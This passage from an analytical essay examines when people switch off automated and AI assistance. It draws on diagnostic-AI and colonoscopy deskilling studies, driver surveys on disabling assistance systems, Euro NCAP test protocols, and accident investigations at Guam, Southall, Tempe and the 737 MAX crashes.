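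Designers can help users notice wrong outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numeric rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

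A red light of this kind may do more good than a switch, because it gives the user a reason to disregard one output while keeping the function on for the others. But the light is a second AI output that can also be wrong. If the rating models make the same mistake as the first model, the light will be green and the doctor may check even less.

Some faults are invisible to any single user. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one patient at a time gets many false alerts but can't count the missed cases. The hospital can count them by comparing alerts with final diagnoses, so it needs the switch for this type of fault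 more than the doctor does.

### Switching off before the error happens

The objection that users may not notice a fault applies to those who switch a function off in response to one. Someone who switches it off in advance only needs to know where errors are likely. For example, a driver who follows Which?'s advice and turns off the speed control on a road where the car gets the limit wrong doesn't have to notice the error while driving.

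Professional users may also know such weak spots. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of AI in colonoscopy. It notes that abnormal tissue can look different in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and that the images used to train the AI may not include such tissue. A hospital could turn the system off for these patients, but it would first need to know that the AI does them more harm than good, since a function that works less well may still find something the doctor overlooks.

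This use of the switch depends on the provider finding and disclosing the conditions in which the function performs poorly, and on somebody turning the function back on afterwards.

Another option is to keep the AI function off while users form a judgement and turn it on when they review that judgement. Users then don't have to suspect an error in any particular case. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. The effect appeared in doctors and laypeople, and it was particularly strong when doctors saw the model's explanation first.

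Deferring less to the AI helps only when the AI is wrong. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9% better.

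The AI scored close to 90% on its own, so doctors who relied on it were usually getting good advice. The trial therefore can't show which order is safer when the AI is often wrong. It was also too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points in the overall score.

Judging first also leaves a record of what the doctor thought without help. Everett and colleagues could therefore see that scores on the key decisions rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the AI and fell in 12. If the AI goes first, nobody knows what the doctor would have decided. A hospital that kept records of doctors' unaided judgments would have much better evidence for deciding whether to leave the function on.

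The order can also influence the AI's answer. Doctors who judged first pasted their own answers into the system before its analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the judge-first cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A doctor may take this agreement as confirmation even though the AI has partly copied the doctor's answers. To give an independent second opinion, the system has to produce its answer without seeing the doctor's.

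Users need time to form their own judgment before they see the AI's output, so this approach suits a diagnosis or a maintenance plan. It can't work for automatic emergency braking, which activates because the driver has not reacted.

### Loss of skill

Switching off an AI function assumes that someone can do the task without it. But a doctor who has worked with AI for months may have become less able to work without it. Researchers call this loss of ability through reliance on automation "deskilling".

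*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The AI was active on some days and inactive on others, on a random schedule. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years in practice.

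Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of the 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%). The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational. The days with AI were chosen at random, but the main comparison was between two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier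 workload could have lowered detection through fatigue or lack of time.

One of the study's results fits his objection. On days with AI in the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the original 28.4%, though not significantly. A heavier schedule or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection on days with and without AI. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less attentive, and the AI made up only part of the loss.

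Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as expected if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after).

Osmani also doubted that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The cause makes no difference to a patient seen on a day when the AI is off, but it matters to the hospital, because a doctor might drop a habit soon after the AI is gone, while a lost skill needs retraining.

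The Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows its results beside the Polish ones. The measures differ between the two countries, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Doctors | Measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
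| Norway, 6 experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the first and last phases in either group. They suggest that the effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, a doctor who often switches between AI and no AI could do worse on the days without it than one who has not used it for months, though nobody has tested this directly.

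The Norwegian result has its own weaknesses. Inexperienced doctors normally improve with practice, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. Some of those in the study also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps after the AI phase than before it and three found more, which looks more like ordinary variation than a decline across the group.

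The Polish study also affects how to interpret trials that compare AI with no AI. If exposure to AI weakens unaided performance, doctors who alternate between working with and without AI will do worse without it than doctors who never used it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that this may exaggerate AI's benefit in randomised trials. In a hospital that already uses AI, however, doctors weakened in this way are the ones who would have to work without it when someone turns it off.

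A decline in one skill may be acceptable if doctors get better at something else. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation. A doctor who leaves some of the searching to the AI might put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their published reply to these and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

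Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation. Hospitals would then use the switch to keep staff able to work without the AI, whether or not it has made a mistake. During routine work, though, patients lose the AI's help while staff practise. In Norway, AI raised detection only among inexperienced doctors, so trainees' patients would lose the most, although trainees arguably need unaided practice most. Simulation avoids this loss, provided that skills practised there carry over to real patients.

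## What drivers do when they can switch assistance off

Cars provide the best record of how people use an off switch. Millions of drivers have one, and insurers, consumer groups and road-safety bodies have asked them how they use it. Researchers have also checked the settings in real cars, and their results differ noticeably from what drivers reported.

### What drivers report

The UADS Institute surveyed more than 500 truck drivers for the German Road Safety Council (DVR). According to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), 59% did not keep their assistance systems on all the time. Trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems* breaks that figure down into 19% who switched systems off frequently and 40% who did so occasionally.

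Lane keeping, which steers a vehicle back when it drifts out of its lane, was by far the least popular function, and 56% of drivers turned it off. Far fewer turned off speed assistance (16%), adaptive cruise control (15%), the turning assistant (8%) or emergency braking (5%). If these are shares of all the drivers, as both accounts suggest, nearly everyone who switched anything off switched off lane keeping. The other figures may be low partly because some trucks lack those functions, and 12% of the drivers didn't know exactly which systems their vehicle had.

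In a January 2025 Which? survey of 1,561 British car owners, 54% said they turned off at least one of five assistance functions at least some of the time. The figures were 46% for speed assistance, 42% for lane keeping, 34% for emergency braking, 32% for drowsiness monitoring and 30% for blind-spot monitoring.

Smy repeats the 34% in *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows* as the share of UK drivers who turn off emergency braking, but Which? doesn't state what it is a share of. If all five figures referred to the whole sample, drivers who switched anything off would have switched off an average of 3.4 of the five functions. That is possible but seems high, so the 34% more likely refers to a smaller group, such as drivers who know that their car has the function. It may also include drivers who turn the function off only occasionally. The figure therefore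 doesn't mean that a third of British cars are driven without emergency braking.

Smy reports mainly on a survey by the Australian insurer AAMI, in which almost one in five drivers had switched off an assistance function. Of those who had, 45% named lane keeping or lane departure warning as the first function they turned off, or about 9% of all drivers surveyed. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025) write in *Driver assist technology saves lives* that nearly 45% of drivers have turned lane keeping off. That can't be right for Australia if only one in five drivers has turned anything off.

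Smy also gives an Australian figure of 16% for emergency braking, again without making clear what it is a percentage of. It is almost certainly a share of the people who had switched something off, because if it were a share of all drivers, emergency braking would be switched off much more often than lane keeping. That would mean about 3% of Australian drivers have turned it off. AAMI questioned people who had made insurance claims, so they may not be typical drivers either.

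Drivers usually reject lane keeping more often than emergency braking, but one survey found the opposite. Censuswide questioned 1,350 British motorists in summer 2026 for Dick Lovett, a car dealer. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech Meant To Save* (2026) reports that 21.3% disabled emergency braking and nearly 18% avoided lane keeping.

| Survey | Lane keeping | Emergency braking | Share of whom |
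|---|---|---|---|
| DVR, German truck drivers | 56% | 5% | Apparently all drivers |
| Which?, UK | 42% | 34% | Not stated, probably drivers with the function |
| AAMI, Australia | 45% | 16% | Drivers who had switched something off (16% by inference) |
| Dick Lovett, UK | Nearly 18% | 21.3% | Not stated |

### What researchers found in real cars

Researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked nearly 2,400 vehicles that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C., for service, so their results don't depend on what drivers remember or are willing to admit, as survey results do. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that lane departure systems were on in 87% of the vehicles that had them, up from 51% in a similar study eight years earlier. Almost all of these systems could steer as well as warn. Steering was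 enabled in 76% of the vehicles, and only the warning in 11%. Front crash prevention (a collision warning or emergency braking) was on in 96%, but in many of these cars the driver can't turn it off.

Only 13% of these lane systems were off, yet about half of the German truck drivers and two fifths of the British car owners said they turned theirs off. Both findings can be true, because a driver who turns off lane keeping on a narrow road and turns it back on afterwards would answer yes in a survey, but a researcher checking the car a week later would find it on. Many cars also turn the function back on at the next start. The countries and vehicles differ too, and people who have their cars serviced at a dealer may look after them better than most.

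A survey estimates how many drivers have ever switched assistance off, while a check of cars' settings comes closer to the share that have it off at any given moment. Estimating the harm from switching off requires the second figure, although a car's settings at a dealership may differ from those used on the road.

### Sound, light and vibration

In the IIHS study, visual speed alerts were on in 71% of vehicles and audible ones in 14%. Drivers seem more willing to tolerate visual speed warnings than audible ones.

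The gap probably exaggerates drivers' dislike of sound. IIHS recommends that carmakers deliver cars with speed warnings enabled, which implies that some arrive with them off, so some of the remaining 86% may never have turned the sound on. The two percentages may also have different bases. IIHS gives the 71% as a share of vehicles that have visual alerts, but the 14% as a share of the vehicles observed, some of which may have had no audible alert.

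Lane departure systems show a similar pattern. Four of the six carmakers in the study mainly used vibration in the seat or steering wheel, or let the driver choose it. The other two still used visual and audible alerts, and drivers left those two carmakers' systems on substantially less often. An earlier IIHS study found the same preference for vibration. The brands' systems and customers differ in other ways too, but the results are consistent with what drivers say about beeping.

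Drivers can easily overlook a light on the dashboard, so a quiet alert is not necessarily better. In Weibull and colleagues' simulator study, drivers who only saw a warning responded later than those who heard it. But if the IIHS rates held everywhere, a visual alert would need only about a fifth of an audible alert's effect per car to match its overall benefit.

IIHS suggests that speeding alerts start with a visual warning and add sound or vibration only if the driver doesn't slow down. It also suggests a tolerance before the sound starts, since drivers who used audible alerts were more likely to have set a higher threshold. A percentage works better than a fixed margin. A 10 mph margin would allow 30 mph in a 20 mph zone without a sound, while a 10% margin would trigger the sound at 22 mph.

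### Why drivers reach for the switch

In the Which? survey, half of the drivers who turned off lane keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. The most common reason for turning off speed assistance was that drivers felt they didn't need it. A better camera might satisfy the drivers who complained about lane keeping, but it would do little for those who don't want speed warnings at all.

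The complaint that assistance is dangerous is most credible for functions that steer or brake. A 75-year-old Hyundai owner told Which? that her car corrected her steering when she crossed the centre line to get round parked cars, and showed a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. Michael Passingham, a car expert at Which?, has driven cars that braked for crossroads that did not exist. He thinks drivers can learn a car's weaknesses, and that even wrong interventions make people drive more consciously. His view rests on his own experience and is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which false alarms made people slower.

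Thatcham Research's tests of three cars support the complaint that speed assistance is often wrong. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that even the best car was wrong at about one in ten speed limit changes, although it showed the correct limit over 98.39% of the distance. Slow updates don't explain the errors, because the testers ignored delays of up to two seconds (Autocar, *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*). Autocar also reports that the three systems represent 10% of those in new cars, so the results apply to more than three models but leave most of the market untested.

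All three cars sometimes displayed speed limits that do not exist in British law, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. A false 5 can set off a beep on any road, while a false 100 prevents the warning at almost any speed. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, wants carmakers to filter out readings that are not legal limits in the country where the car is being driven. This would be easy, but it wouldn't help the driver behind the truck with a "60" on its tarpaulin, because 60 is a plausible limit.

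Thatcham concluded that the MG's error rate, about one change in four, is too high for most drivers to accept, and that even the best car was not good enough for widespread acceptance. Thatcham's chief executive, Jonathan Hewett, said that such systems frustrate drivers "and they turn it off". This is plausible, but Thatcham measured how well the cars read limits, not how drivers reacted to mistakes.

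Besides making a function accurate, a carmaker has to decide how early it should act. Smy quotes Al-Ani telling Which? that a car set to intervene sooner is "inherently more insurable, but also more annoying to drive". Sorkin made much the same point about alarm thresholds in 1988. Earlier intervention prevents more crashes while the function stays on, but it also gives drivers more reasons to turn it off.

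DVR puts much of the blame on poor training. About 32% of the German truck drivers had received no instruction in using the systems, and another 45% had received only informal tips from colleagues. Haghani and colleagues add that one feature can have a dozen or more names across brands, and that many people learn by trial and error. Some give up on a function because they don't know its limits, for example that lane keeping won't work on an unsealed road.

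Better training would surely help some drivers, but neither account of the German survey compares trained with untrained drivers, so it is unclear how often training would keep them from switching assistance off. Warnings, errors and interventions distracted or annoyed 53% of the drivers, and training can't prevent false alarms. Almost 80% still considered the technology useful.

Switching assistance off is sometimes sensible. In roadworks, old and new lane markings can overlap and cause a lane-keeping system to give false warnings. If drivers switch the system off for this reason, BG Verkehr, the German accident insurer for the transport industry, advises them to turn it back on as soon as possible and to keep emergency braking on even in roadworks. A driver who switches lane keeping off in roadworks and follows this advice would still count among the 59% in the DVR survey.

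### What drivers give up

The protection at stake depends on the function and on which crashes researchers count.

| Function | Crashes counted | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Rear-end, US | 50% fewer | Haghani and colleagues |
| Emergency braking | Rear-end, US | 46% fewer | Smy |
| Emergency braking with pedestrian detection | Collisions with vulnerable road users, US | 9% fewer | Smy |
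| Emergency braking | Rear-end and intersection, international study | 10.7% fewer | Haghani and colleagues |
| Collision warning without braking | Rear-end, US | 27% fewer | Haghani and colleagues |
| Lane keeping | Crash rate, international study | 19.1% fewer | Haghani and colleagues |
| Blind-spot monitoring | Lane-change and merging, international study | 3.5% fewer | Haghani and colleagues |

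In the American data, emergency braking roughly halves one common type of crash, but estimates of the reduction in crashes range from 9% to 50%, so the larger figure shouldn't be applied to all crashes. The gap between automatic braking and a warning alone suggests that much of the benefit comes from the car acting when the driver doesn't.

Haghani and colleagues call lane keeping both the most effective and the most disliked of these functions. IIHS is more reserved about its effectiveness. It estimates that lane departure systems could address up to 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles, but says they have so far had less effect on insurance claims and police-reported crashes than front crash prevention. This is partly because minor rear-end crashes are so common. A function that prevents a few head-on collisions may save more lives than one that prevents many minor crashes,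 yet have a smaller effect on claims data.

IIHS also suspects that lane systems achieved less at first because so many drivers had them switched off. If so, the measured reductions understate the protection a driver loses by switching the function off, and any safety assessment has to correct for this.

Turning off adaptive cruise control may not make driving less safe. Haghani and colleagues report that some studies link the system to an 8% increase in crash rates, possibly because drivers rely on it too much or pay less attention. The 15% of truck drivers who turned it off were therefore not necessarily taking a risk.

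The evidence does not show how many crashes happened because a driver had turned off a function that would have prevented them. The surveys record what people turn off but not whether they later crash, and IIHS recorded cars' settings but did not follow the cars afterwards. Crash studies estimate a function's average benefit across many vehicles, not the effect of drivers turning it off.

Comparing the crash records of drivers who switch assistance off with those of drivers who leave it on wouldn't show whether switching it off makes crashes more likely. People who turn off a speed warning because they like to drive fast would probably crash more often even with the warning on. Others turn off lane keeping only on narrow roads, where crashes may be more likely anyway. Researchers would need to know whether the function was on at the moment of each crash, and how far comparable drivers travelled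 on similar roads with it on and with it off. Carmakers could in principle collect this data from connected cars.

### How the crash-test bodies have responded

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has contributed to the problem. According to Which?, the programme gave points for some assistance functions simply for being fitted, so carmakers could gain from functions that drivers then turned off. Euro NCAP (2025) acknowledged criticism of annoying warnings and intrusive interventions when it announced its 2026 rating system, which also assesses assistance in real-world driving.

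Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), testers now drive each car at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries, partly at night. The protocol measures speed-limit accuracy by distance and by event, where an event is a change in either the real or the displayed limit. Including events makes this a better test of false alarms than distance alone, because a car loses marks if it reads the "60" on a truck as a new limit.

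However, the pass mark is low. Cars need more than 80% by distance and more than 80% by event, with a 10% tolerance on the event score. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* describes a short demonstration in which a Volvo EX90 passed with 80% by distance and 76% for changes. The MG that Thatcham found unacceptable would apparently pass too, with 91.3% by distance and 74.3% for changes, although the two organisations used different routes and counted events slightly differently.

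For lane keeping, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) offers five points for "driver acceptance". To earn the two that depend on how the steering feels, a system must let the driver hold the wheel against it with no more than 3 newton metres of torque, plus a tolerance of 0.5, and the correction must either turn the wheel gently or bring the car back on a steady path.

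A car earns the other three points by using its driver-monitoring camera to tell a deliberate lane change from a drift. If the driver is watching the road and steers across a line on purpose, the car should not intervene, or should steer with much less force. It must keep its normal sensitivity at the edge of the road and when another car is oncoming or overtaking. This would help the Hyundai owner get past parked cars on an empty street without turning anything off.

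If the driver turns off the monitoring camera, though, the car can no longer detect whether they are attentive and has to return lane keeping to normal sensitivity within a second. In the Which? survey, 32% said they had turned drowsiness monitoring off. Drivers who do that because they find it annoying could make lane keeping more intrusive, and then want to turn that off as well.

Euro NCAP also makes emergency lane keeping less convenient to switch off. A car earns points in the lane-departure tests only if the system is on at the start of every journey and cannot be turned off with a single short push of a button. IIHS found that drivers left lane systems on more often when the control was in a settings menu than when it was a button. But a menu is a poor place for a control that a driver needs when entering confusing roadworks.

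ANCAP, the Australasian counterpart, has made similar changes. CarExpert's *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here* reports penalties for intrusive or poorly calibrated systems, and Carsales' *ANCAP to overhaul “irritating, complicated” safety systems* says on-road tests will assess how gently or aggressively lane keeping acts. Some carmakers have responded to complaints. Smy reports that Leapmotor recalibrated some functions of its C10 after customers and journalists called them too sensitive, and that Mitsubishi used a software update to make the Triton's driver monitoring less sensitive.

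Euro NCAP plans to add road tests of lane keeping from 2029. It aims to add road tests of driver monitoring the same year, and would count false warnings in them. Baut (2026) reports in *Trop de bips dans votre voiture neuve ?* that Euro NCAP also intends, from 2029, to penalise cars that beep too much. Adriano Palao, who leads the new speed-limit test, told What Car? that Euro NCAP can do nothing about the audible speed warnings, which he attributes to EU law and doesn't consider beneficial. Carmakers may be able to use vibration instead, because the EU rules, as IIHS describes them, also accept it.

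## Accidents involving safety functions that were off or could not be turned off

Accident investigators can sometimes work out how switching off a function affected a single event, which crash statistics don't show. They reconstruct what the function would have done, who turned it off and why. Because they only investigate when something has gone wrong, their findings can't show how often people switch a function off without harm.

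A protective function was inactive in three well-documented accidents, at Guam and Southall in 1997 and in Tempe in 2018. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the pilots could not stop a harmful function. Only the Tempe crash involved machine learning. The other accidents are still relevant to AI functions because false alarms, forgotten suppressions and badly designed switches can occur however the software was made.

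### Guam: a warning that covered almost nothing

On a rainy night in August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 from Seoul flew into a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The captain, who was tired, had descended too early.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had software on the island meant to catch this mistake. Its minimum safe altitude warning system compared each aircraft's height with a stored map of the terrain. If an aircraft was too low, or soon would be, the system alerted the radar controller with a sound and a signal on the screen, so that the controller could have the pilots warned.

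*Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (NTSB, 2000) describes how the FAA disabled the minimum safe altitude warning system at Guam. The system originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, but controllers complained of many false alerts. In 1993 the FAA developed new software that suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar, and it began using the software in February 1995. This left coverage only in a ring one nautical mile wide, which was less than 4% of the original area and far from the runway.

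The Guam facility had asked for the change, and the FAA's regional office had approved it as a temporary solution. The FAA could not explain the specific reasons to investigators. The *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit in the investigation, describes the suppression as "neither a fluke nor a malfunction", although FlightGlobal initially reported a software error.

The FAA also missed two chances to reverse the suppression. Its inspectors noted it in July 1995, but only as an "informational" item that required no action. They inspected the facility again in April 1997 and did not mention it.

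Investigators later simulated the original settings and found that the alarm would have sounded 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The radar controller was no longer in radio contact with the crew, so he would have had to call the airport tower, and the tower would have had to call the pilots. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was long enough for both calls and for the crew to avoid the hill.

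That is plausible, but it would have required several people to react well. When the alarm would have gone off, the controller was on the phone to another control centre, and he stayed on the call for eight more seconds. A second warning system at the facility, which the FAA had left on, showed a silent alert six seconds before the crash, but the controller wasn't monitoring the flight. In the cockpit, the captain had failed to react properly to an automatic altitude callout and to his first officer's call to abandon the landing. Investigators blamed the accident mainly on the crew and listed the suppression as a contributing factor.

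The FAA restored the full system 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have heard roughly 16,000 during the two and a half years the system was suppressed, and the old settings would presumably have produced more. An alarm with that record is almost always false, so the controllers had good reason to complain, but one of the suppressed alarms might have saved 228 people.

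The quick repair suggests that the FAA could have adjusted the system much earlier instead of suppressing it, although better software or terrain maps may have made the repair easier by 1997. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA also had 191 of these warning systems inspected across the United States and corrected errors at three airports.

Surprisingly, none of the 15 recommendations in the final report deals with the suppression itself. The closest is a compulsory briefing for controllers about the radar controller's mistakes. FAA rules already allowed only temporary suppression and called for a short written report, but evidently nothing forced anyone to end the suppression.

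Even an organisation under scrutiny can find it hard to tell whether an alarm is on. In September 1999, an FAA representative said that the Guam tower was now receiving audible low-altitude alerts. The tower had the equipment, but the alerts could sound there only if the radar facility transferred responsibility for the aircraft's data to the tower, and the facility never did so. The FAA corrected this in October, after questions from the NTSB.

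### Southall: running without a replacement

Six weeks after the Guam crash, a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Railway staff had switched off the train's Automatic Warning System after it developed a fault. The system sounds a horn at caution and stop signals and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't acknowledge the horn. A more capable system on the train, which could have stopped it at the red signal, was also off.

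A public inquiry led by the lawyer John Uff investigated the accident. The driver had missed two caution signals before the red one, an error the warning system was meant to prevent. A court later fined the operator, Great Western Trains, £1.5 million because it had no system to stop high-speed trains from making long journeys with the warning inactive.

Isolating the faulty equipment was not unreasonable, since a warning system that brakes a train at random is also a hazard. The greater mistake was to keep running the train at full speed with nothing in its place. The operator could have taken the train out of service, slowed it down or put a second person in the cab. An organisation that turns off an AI function can likewise change how people work while the function is off.

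### Tempe: two braking systems and no braking

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Volvo had fitted the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's test setup deactivated both while its own system was driving. Two systems that control the same brakes may interfere with each other, which can be a good reason to deactivate one. However, the NTSB found that Uber had not replaced the full capabilities of Volvo's functions and had therefore removed a layer of protection.

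Uber's system combined data from lidar (a laser scanner), radar and cameras, and used trained models to help classify what it detected. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier movements to predict where she would go. It never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path.

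The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

The suppression left 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. By then the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow down gradually in that case, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. Braking for 1.2 seconds at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared could have reduced the speed by up to 19 mph, though the system also limited how quickly the braking could build up.

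The operator could have taken control at any time by braking, steering or pressing a red knob. But she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Investigators called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. Uber had suppressed the automatic response to avoid false alarms and relied on the operator instead, but it did little to keep her attentive. It had made complacency more dangerous by reducing the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked how operators behaved, although it had recordings of them.

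The Daily Beast's *Uber Turned Off Braking System in Fatal 2018 Autonomous Driving Test* reports that, according to investigators, Volvo's system would probably have prevented the death. Such estimates are never certain, but this one makes turning the system off much harder to defend.

After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system drove, so the two systems could evidently be made to work together. Uber also let its system brake hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

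The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It also asked the federal road-safety agency to require safety assessments from companies that test automated cars, and Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing tests. None of the six specifically mentions the deactivated braking, which Uber had already restored.

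### Decisions taken away from the controls

Organisations switched off the protection long before the accidents at Guam and in Tempe, and at Southall an organisation let the train run without it. Investigators could not find any published notice that the altitude warning at Guam was suppressed, so the Korean Air crew probably did not know. An FAA inspection report mentioned such a notice, but the FAA told investigators that it would not normally issue one. In Tempe, Uber had deactivated the car manufacturer's emergency braking, and the operator was responsible for handling emergencies.

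At Guam, the suppression passed through a local facility, a regional office and a technical centre without anyone stopping it, even though an organisation ought to make better decisions than an annoyed driver because it has more data, more time and specialists to consult. Staff at each may have assumed that another had considered the risk. The people who made the decision also had no alarm to remind them of it afterwards.

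The decision to suppress the warning system at Guam also lasted much longer than a driver's decision to turn off lane keeping. If a car resets lane keeping at every start, the driver has to decide again on each trip. Nothing reset the warning system at Guam, and the suppression carried over into new software in April 1996. In industrial plants, such a suppression is called a bypass and would normally need an owner and an end date.

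An administrator at a hospital or a vehicle fleet could set an AI function's alert threshold so high that it never warns anyone, while the settings screen still lists the function as active. Similarly, the system at Guam was formally in operation but monitored only a thin ring of airspace far from the airport.

### The 737 MAX: a switch that pilots couldn't rely on

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs.

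Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which used conventional software, not a trained model. MCAS was meant to push the nose down when it was too high relative to the oncoming air. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle determines whether the aircraft tends to climb or descend. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, the stabiliser with electric thumb switches.

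MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily. A pilot could interrupt it by trimming the nose up with a thumb switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

Pilots also had two "stab trim" cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that a crew had used them on the same aircraft the night before the Lion Air crash and avoided a similar disaster. Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610*, a commentary on the accident, finds no apparent attempt by the next morning's crew to disable the electric trim.

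Gaps in the flight manual and training may help explain why the crew did not use the switch. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes the head of Indonesia's investigation committee, who said that neither the manual nor the crew's training had included information about MCAS. According to The Independent, the official Indonesian report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that this "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems".

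The symptoms were also confusing. The existing checklist was for a stabiliser that kept moving on its own, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed against it and then started again. The same bad sensor data triggered a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, which kept the aircraft under control for a while but did not stop MCAS from activating again.

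The Independent reports that a third pilot, travelling as a passenger on the flight deck, helped the previous night's crew resolve the problem. He didn't have to fly the aircraft, so he was free to work out what it was doing. An off switch is a poor last line of defence if using it successfully depends on having an extra pilot in the cockpit.

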